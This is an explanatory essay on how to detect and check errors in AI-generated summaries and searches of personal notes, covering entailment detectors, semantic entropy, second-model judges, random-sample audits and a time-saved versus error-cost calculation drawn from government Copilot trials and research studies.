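Language models also overstate real findings. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee of almost 5,000 summaries by ten leading models. The models drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. Such a summary could quote the paper accurately and still overstate its findings.

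### Testing whether a passage supports a claim

An entailment check compares meanings instead of words. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. "The tenancy ends on 31 March 2027" entails "The tenancy ends in spring 2027" but not "The landlady wants the flat back in 2027". Developers train a small model on labelled pairs of texts, which then scores new pairs. HHEM, the detector used for Vectara's leaderboard, is a classifier that does much the same thing.

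In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) found that the detector HHEM caught 67% of hallucinated answers to short questions and wrongly flagged 13% of sound ones. It caught only 32% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 21% of sound ones. HHEM gives each summary a single score, which stays high when most of the sentences are correct.

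The researchers then split each summary into segments, matched each one to the relevant part of the source, and flagged the summary if any segment scored badly. This caught 54% of the hallucinated summaries, but false alarms rose to 31%.

About half of the test items contained hallucinations, a much higher share than most users would see. The table applies the same detection rates to 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are faulty.

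| What HHEM checks | Faulty outputs caught | Faulty outputs missed | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 67 | 33 | 121 |
| Summaries, scored whole | 32 | 68 | 185 |
| Summaries, scored in segments | 54 | 46 | 279 |

With segments, the user would have to reread 333 summaries to find 54 faulty ones. Rereading 333 at random would turn up about 33, so the detector helps, but not enough for anyone to rely on the summaries it passes. The commercial version of HHEM seems to be much better, but the one that Zhang and colleagues describe is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, where it checks a 2,000-token text in about a second and a half, so private notes never have to leave the machine.

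An entailment check doesn't test whether the passage is the right one. "The lease on the Renault ends on 14 June 2028" arguably entails "The lease ends on 14 June 2028", so an answer about the car could pass when the question was about the flat. A strict check should catch attribution drift, since a lecturer's doubt about a date doesn't entail that the date is wrong. However, a detector that has partly learned to give similar wording a high score may miss it.

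The check misses omissions because it tests only the claims a summary makes. A reverse check, which tests whether the summary covers each sentence of the source, would show that the short summary of the Paris note left out the rule about refunds. That could work for a six-line note, but a good summary of a long report leaves out most of the report's sentences, so nearly all the flags would be useless.

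### Asking the same question several times

If a model is guessing, its answers tend to change from one attempt to the next. Semantic entropy, the method in the 2024 *Nature* paper that used "confabulation" for arbitrary errors, measures how much they change in meaning. Software asks the question several times, often ten, and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. "31 March 2027" and "the end of March 2027" would therefore count as one answer. In its simplest form, the score is

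> semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of answers in one group. Suppose a model answers the question about the lease ten times and gives March 2027 seven times, September 2027 twice and June 2028 once. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested semantic entropy on three sets of general-knowledge questions, using two small models that answered from memory. Semantic entropy scored between 0.70 and 0.83, which is useful but far from reliable.

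The same paper shows that earlier studies overstated how well many detectors work. Those studies often judged whether an answer was wrong by its word overlap with a reference answer, using a measure called ROUGE. If the reference is "Jane Austen" and the model writes "It was Jane Austen who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice, first published in 1813", the ROUGE score is about 0.24. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.3, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination because it is long. A detector that only reacts to length then appears to find errors.

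When the researchers used a language model to grade the answers instead, several detectors did much worse. The AUROC of perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's words were according to its own predictions, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on one set of questions. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives 31%. Semantic entropy fell less on the same questions, from 0.84 to 0.73. But simple measures of answer length often did as well as semantic entropy or better.

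Repetition misses any error that the model makes every time. If the search always retrieves the note about the Renault, the model may give 14 June 2028 in all ten attempts, with an entropy of zero. This is probably a bigger problem for work on documents than for questions answered from memory, because the same misleading passage is in the prompt each time. The method also suits short answers better than summaries, which can differ between attempts just because they include different points.

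A user can apply the idea manually by asking an important question again in a new chat. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and the user knows to open the file. Agreement is less informative because both answers could still be wrong.

### Using a second model as a judge

A second language model can check a whole summary. The user gives it the source and the summary and asks it to list every statement that the source doesn't support. The model can use context better than a small classifier can, and it can explain why it flagged each statement.

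*The Illusion of Progress* compared one such judge, GPT-4o-mini, with three human annotators on 200 answers. The judge caught 96% of the answers the annotators considered wrong, but about a quarter of the answers it flagged were right. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so ordinary answers may be easier to judge. But the judge could compare each answer with a short correct one, which is simpler than comparing a summary with a long document.

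In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a model acting as judge had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.97 across length groups for texts of up to about 850 characters. Its AUROC fell to 0.80 for the longest tenth of texts, but that group had only 31 texts, so the drop may be due to chance. A detector that used signals from inside the model scored about 0.96 to 0.98 across the same length groups, but people who use a chatbot through its website can't see those signals.

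AI judges seem to struggle more with long responses. In the FACTS tests, GPT-5 missed about a third of the responses that human raters had failed and rejected many that the raters had accepted. In interviews for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), participants were reluctant to rely fully on AI to check citations because they weren't sure they could trust its judgements.

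A judge may also have the same biases as the first model. If a model adds salt to a bread recipe that leaves it out on purpose, a second model may not flag the addition. A judge from a different developer may miss somewhat different errors. Having the judge quote the relevant source sentence with each objection also helps, because the user can then dismiss false alarms quickly.

### Auditing a random sample

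None of these methods gives a user the error rate for their own collection, but checking a random sample does. The user numbers the tool's outputs, uses a random number generator to pick 60, and compares each with its source. Picking the most recent or most interesting outputs instead could skew the result, because they may be easier or harder than the rest. For tags, it's best to read the note and choose tags before looking at the tool's, since a suggested tag can seem right just because it's there.

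If all 60 outputs are correct, the true error rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, each output has a 95% chance of being correct, so the chance of 60 correct outputs in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. Statisticians use a shortcut for samples with no errors:

> highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of outputs checked

A user who wants to rule out an error rate above 1% would therefore need to check about 300 outputs and find no errors. If the sample of 60 contains three errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 14%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a good tool from a terrible one, but too wide to help choose between two good ones.

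The 60 outputs should come from different documents. Errors cluster within summaries, so 60 claims from three summaries reveal much less than one claim from each of 60 summaries. The result applies only to the version of the tool that produced the outputs, so a product that switches to a new model needs a new audit.

Missing tags are much harder to check for than wrong ones. If the tool that missed 10 of the 40 "travel" notes left 950 notes without that tag, a random sample of 60 from those 950 would contain none of the 10 about half the time. The user would then wrongly conclude that the tool had missed nothing. Searching the 950 notes for words such as "hotel", "flight" and "train" would probably find more of the missed ones, although it can't give an unbiased error rate.

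A user can combine a detector with random sampling. They reread everything the detector flags, then check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors the detector missed.

An audit measures how common errors are but leaves most of them in place. The interviewees in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* suggested giving the most attention to the most important citations. In personal notes, the equivalent would be the dates, amounts and decisions that someone is about to act on. The traveller has good reason to look up the cancellation terms before booking the hotel, even without checking the rest of the summary.

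### Instructions that make checking cheaper

How long a check takes depends partly on what the user asked for. The students who checked claims for HalluHard needed about five minutes for each, but comparing a claim with a quoted sentence takes seconds. A user can ask for answers in that form:

> Answer only from the attached notes. First copy the sentences you are relying on, word for word, each with its file name. Then answer in one or two sentences, and say who made each claim. If the notes don't contain the answer, write "not in my notes".

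For the question about the lease, a good response would begin by quoting the line from the contract and the line about the phone call. The user could then see the conflict between March and September without opening either file, even if the answer below the quotes mentioned only one date. Quoting first may also reduce errors, because the exact words are then close to the answer as the model writes it. But the model can still quote the wrong passage, overstate the right one, or leave out a passage that would change the answer.

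The wording of a prompt can strongly affect how often a model declines to answer. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess if unsure. Telling a model that it may decline doesn't always work, however. Nishisako and colleagues told all six of their cancer chatbots that they could, but the ones that relied on memory never did. The ones confined to the official website declined every question that it didn't cover. The instruction seems to work much better when the model has a specific text to search for the answer.

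If the model uses a fixed phrase such as "not in my notes", the user can also find those replies easily later. Some of them will be wrong, as some of the cancer chatbots' refusals were. The user can quickly check by searching the files for keywords, but this can also miss the answer if the note uses different words.

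## When do errors and checking cost more than the tool saves?

A tool that makes undetected errors can still be worth using if the errors waste less time than the tool saves. For a single item, such as a note or a contract, the calculation is

> net benefit = time saved − checking time − (error rate × share of errors missed × cost of a missed error)

Time saved is the time the job takes by hand minus the time the user spends getting the tool to do it. Checking time includes fixing any mistakes the user finds. The error rate is the share of outputs with at least one mistake that matters, and it counts omissions and wrong tags as well as false statements. The share missed is the fraction of those outputs that get past the user's check. The time lost per missed error is the average time it eventually wastes, with any lost money converted into a rough number of hours.

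### Tagging notes and summarising contracts

Suppose someone wants to tag 1,000 notes, which would take 30 seconds each by hand, or 500 minutes. A tool suggests the tags, and the user spends 10 seconds checking each note, or 167 minutes. The tool gets 8% of the notes wrong and the user misses half of these, so 40 notes end up with a wrong or missing tag. If each one later wastes two minutes, the user loses another 80 minutes. The tool saves about 250 minutes (500 − 167 − 80).

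The same person also has 30 contracts to summarise. The tool saves nine minutes on each after checking, or 270 minutes in total. It makes an error in 10% of the summaries and the user again misses half of them, an average of 1.5 missed errors. An error about a notice period could lead to another year of payments and a long argument by email. If each missed error loses the user ten hours, the average total loss is 900 minutes, which is 630 more than the tool saved.

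These numbers are illustrative. The table shows how much each one would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the tool to break even.

| Quantity | Tagging: assumed | Tagging: break-even | Contracts: assumed | Contracts: break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved per item, after checking | 20 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 9 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Error rate | 8% | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| Share of errors missed | 50% | none | 50% | 15% |
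| Cost of a missed error | 2 minutes | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 10 hours | 3 hours |

Even if the user checked every tag and missed every error, the tool would still save 173 minutes on tagging. The user would do better not to check, because checking takes 167 minutes and prevents only 80 minutes of wasted time. Without checking, the tool would save 340 minutes. Checking would save time overall if a missed error wasted more than about four minutes, as it easily could with a tag for tax receipts.

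If the user would never have tagged the notes by hand, the 500 minutes aren't a saving. The benefit is then the time the tags save in later searches, which could be a lot or almost nothing.

For the contracts, the time lost to each missed error matters most and is the hardest number to estimate. Ten hours is probably too high an average. If one missed error in four wasted ten hours and the rest were harmless, the average would be two and a half hours, and the tool would save 45 minutes over the 30 contracts.

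A more accurate model would also help, but only if its error rate were below 3%. The best model on Vectara's leaderboard in late 2025 was slightly above that.

More careful checking is another option. Cutting the share of missed errors from 50% to 10% would be worth 24 minutes per contract. But the tool would still beat working by hand only if the extra checking took less than three minutes, which might be enough to look up the dates and amounts but not to reread the contract.

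Luck also matters when errors are rare but each one wastes a lot of time. About one user in five (0.95³⁰, or 21%) would get through all 30 contracts without a missed error, save 270 minutes and conclude that the tool was reliable. Everyone else would lose at least 330 minutes.

### What people say they save

Most trials of AI assistants report time saved, and most rely on users' own estimates. The UK government announced that civil servants saved an average of 26 minutes a day using tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Word, Outlook and other Microsoft programs and can search and summarise the user's work files. The figure came from an experiment with 20,000 staff that had no formal comparison group, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

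That department's own trial did have a comparison group: it surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without about eight routine tasks. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, with larger savings for searching for information (26 minutes) and summarising it (24 minutes). Staff had not received Copilot at random, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. Without those for interest in AI and experience with it, the estimate was 11 minutes.

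The 19 minutes is also the average of the eight task estimates, which total 155 minutes a day. Yet only 30% of the users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour. The survey is reasonable evidence that Copilot saved some time, but its answers are too rough to use as measurements.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) analysed 300 diaries, each covering one week in late 2024. For every task, staff recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They reported saving an average of 1.6 hours when summarising research and 1.1 hours when searching for existing information.

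The researchers then counted the time as a loss whenever someone had not used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This cut the savings to 0.8 hours for summarising research and 0.7 for searching. Counting the extra tasks as a loss may be too harsh for personal notes. Someone who tags 300 saved articles only because a tool makes it easy has spent extra time, but may be glad to have the tags.

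The savings also vary a lot between people. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers, 45% of whom used AI for work at least once a month. Of all the workers, 33% said it saved them at least an hour a week, so about a quarter of the regular users saved less than that. Because the 9% who reported saving at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved, the average saving is a poor guide to what a new user can expect.

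The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) lists finding and summarising information among Copilot's clearest benefits, but the Treasury didn't measure the time saved on these tasks.

### What happened when researchers used a clock

The Department for Business and Trade also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. In the summarising task, participants had to describe the main similarities and differences between two reports. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results out of five.

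| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users finished their summaries 29 minutes sooner, and the summaries were more accurate. But only three people used Copilot for this task and two worked without it, so one slow or careless person could account for much of the gap.

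The other rows show why self-reports and time savings can mislead. Staff reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but people observed using it were slower and made more mistakes. Copilot saved almost eight minutes on slides, but the work was much less accurate. The accuracy scores are useful because they reflect the errors left in the finished work after whatever checking people chose to do, though they don't measure the consequences of those errors.

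Both UK trials tested Copilot in late 2024 or early 2025, and today's models are considerably better. Newer trials with timed tasks and a larger control group would be more informative.

### Was checking counted?

A reported time saving is hard to interpret if it's unclear whether people subtracted the time they spent checking. In the diaries, staff recorded how long each task took, with no instruction on whether to include checking, and answered a separate question about checking. For 48% of the meeting summaries and transcripts, staff said they had spent less time checking than they would have without Copilot. The output may have needed few corrections, or staff may have checked it less carefully.

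The Department for Work and Pensions didn't estimate checking time separately, but a few of the 19 users it interviewed said checking had cancelled out the time saved. One had gone back to check that Copilot's results were relevant and felt it would have been better to do the job manually from the start.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, asked 637 scientists in the US and UK more directly about checking. They found that AI saved an average of nearly seven hours a week. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), this average covers only the scientists who reported a net saving, so the average for everyone surveyed would be lower.

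Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The word "net" suggests the seven hours already exclude checking, but describing checking as a share of the time saved suggests they don't. If they don't, someone who spends a quarter of the seven hours checking keeps five and a quarter.

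These are also self-reports. Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have over-represented frequent AI users. Many of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI products.

Codreanu, interviewed by Gamble in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), calls this checking a "verification tax" and doesn't expect better models to remove it entirely, partly because science will still need experiments and clinical tests. This matters less for personal notes, because the user can check a summary of a contract by reading the contract. Better models could therefore reduce the work of checking notes more than the work of checking a prediction about a protein.

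Usage logs avoid the problems of self-reporting. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request needed more expertise. The logs don't record whether a scientist also opened the original paper, and a request to revise isn't necessarily a check, so the rate of checking could be higher or lower than a third.

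None of these studies measured the last part of the formula, the cost of errors that people missed. The savings they report don't subtract that cost, and the contract example shows that it can be larger than everything else in the formula combined.

### Errors that stay in a private archive

A sceptic can accept that these tools save office workers time and still object to using them on private notes. At work, a colleague who reads a summary may notice an error. Nobody else normally reads a person's private notes, so an error the owner misses stays in them.

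People may also check their own notes less carefully than work they send to others. Some civil servants told the Department for Business and Trade that they might not review Copilot's output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. They may also overestimate how much they check. In a poll in Sood (2026), *After the latest NotebookLM update, I'm rethinking how much I trust AI*, 69% of 365 voters said they trust AI tools for research but always double-check the facts. But the students in Ouyang and Narechania's experiment rarely opened a reference, even when their task was to judge accuracy.

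An error can also do more harm as it gets older. Suppose the student with the notes on Dr Osei's lecture files a summary that reads "the dating is wrong". The next day, the student would probably remember that this was only Dr Osei's opinion. Three years later, the student may have only the summary to rely on, and could repeat the claim in a dissertation as an established fact. If the student has deleted the original notes, there will be nothing left to check the summary against.

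The errors also accumulate. If someone saves ten summaries a week and 5% contain an undetected error, they will have 130 faulty summaries after five years. A retrieval tool can then find one of these in the archive and base a new answer on it. That answer will match its source and have a working citation, so the usual checks won't catch the error.

Short trials can't measure this kind of harm. Each diary covered one week, and the Department for Business and Trade acknowledges that it couldn't assess long-term effects. People filing a summary don't know how they will use it later, so when they decide how carefully to check it, they can't estimate how much time a missed error would waste, and may assume two minutes when the error will take up ten hours.

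This is a good argument against replacing notes with summaries or relying on an old summary for an important decision, but a weaker one against keeping summaries as a guide to the notes.

### Keeping originals and finding documents

If users keep the original with the summary, they can still correct an error long after it was made. They can label each summary as AI-generated and link it to its source file. A retrieval tool can still use the summaries to find passages, as long as it takes its answers from the originals.

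Keeping the originals can change the result for the contracts, because the user can open a contract before acting on anything in its summary. If the user does this for ten of the 30 contracts and takes three minutes each time, it uses 30 of the 270 minutes saved and leaves 240.

Users can still miss omissions, since a summary that leaves out a renewal date gives them no reason to look for one. A single mistake of this kind that took ten hours to deal with would outweigh the 240 minutes saved. Copying renewal dates into a calendar directly from the contracts would be safer.

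The formula also understates the tool's value, because it treats work done by hand as free of errors. People mishear lectures, copy down wrong dates and misremember who said what. The wrong date for the Eiffel Tower in the Paris note was the writer's own mistake. Mogull's review found that published researchers misrepresent their sources too.

A fairer calculation would count only the errors the tool adds. In the contract example, 5% of the summaries have an undetected error. If the user's own summaries would have had equally costly errors in 3.5% of cases, the tool would break even. If the user's rate were also 5%, the tool would save the full 270 minutes. The tests of summaries discussed earlier don't provide a human error rate, and the five people observed summarising reports are too few to estimate one from.

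Writing a summary by hand does have one advantage that the error rates don't measure, which is that the writer has read the contract and may remember enough of it to notice later that something in the summary looks wrong.

Some uses avoid most of the problem because the user sees errors immediately. If someone asks which file has the contract for the flat and the tool opens the one for the Renault, they can see the mistake in seconds and search again. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions complained that Copilot sometimes returned documents that merely shared a word with their request, but they noticed these errors at once. For such uses, the share of missed errors in the formula is close to zero, and each error wastes only a few seconds.

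Sood describes using NotebookLM in this way to find where a psychology thesis had discussed particular theories and findings. Sood had written the thesis, so could have recognised wrong answers fairly easily. At first, Sood checked the answers paragraph by paragraph and found them consistently on the right track. This is only one person's experience, but it's a sensible way to start with a new tool.

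A search can still fail without the user noticing. The tool may wrongly report that a document does not exist, which is easy to catch if the user remembers writing it. It may also find an old contract and miss the newer one, which is more dangerous because the old contract looks like a successful result.
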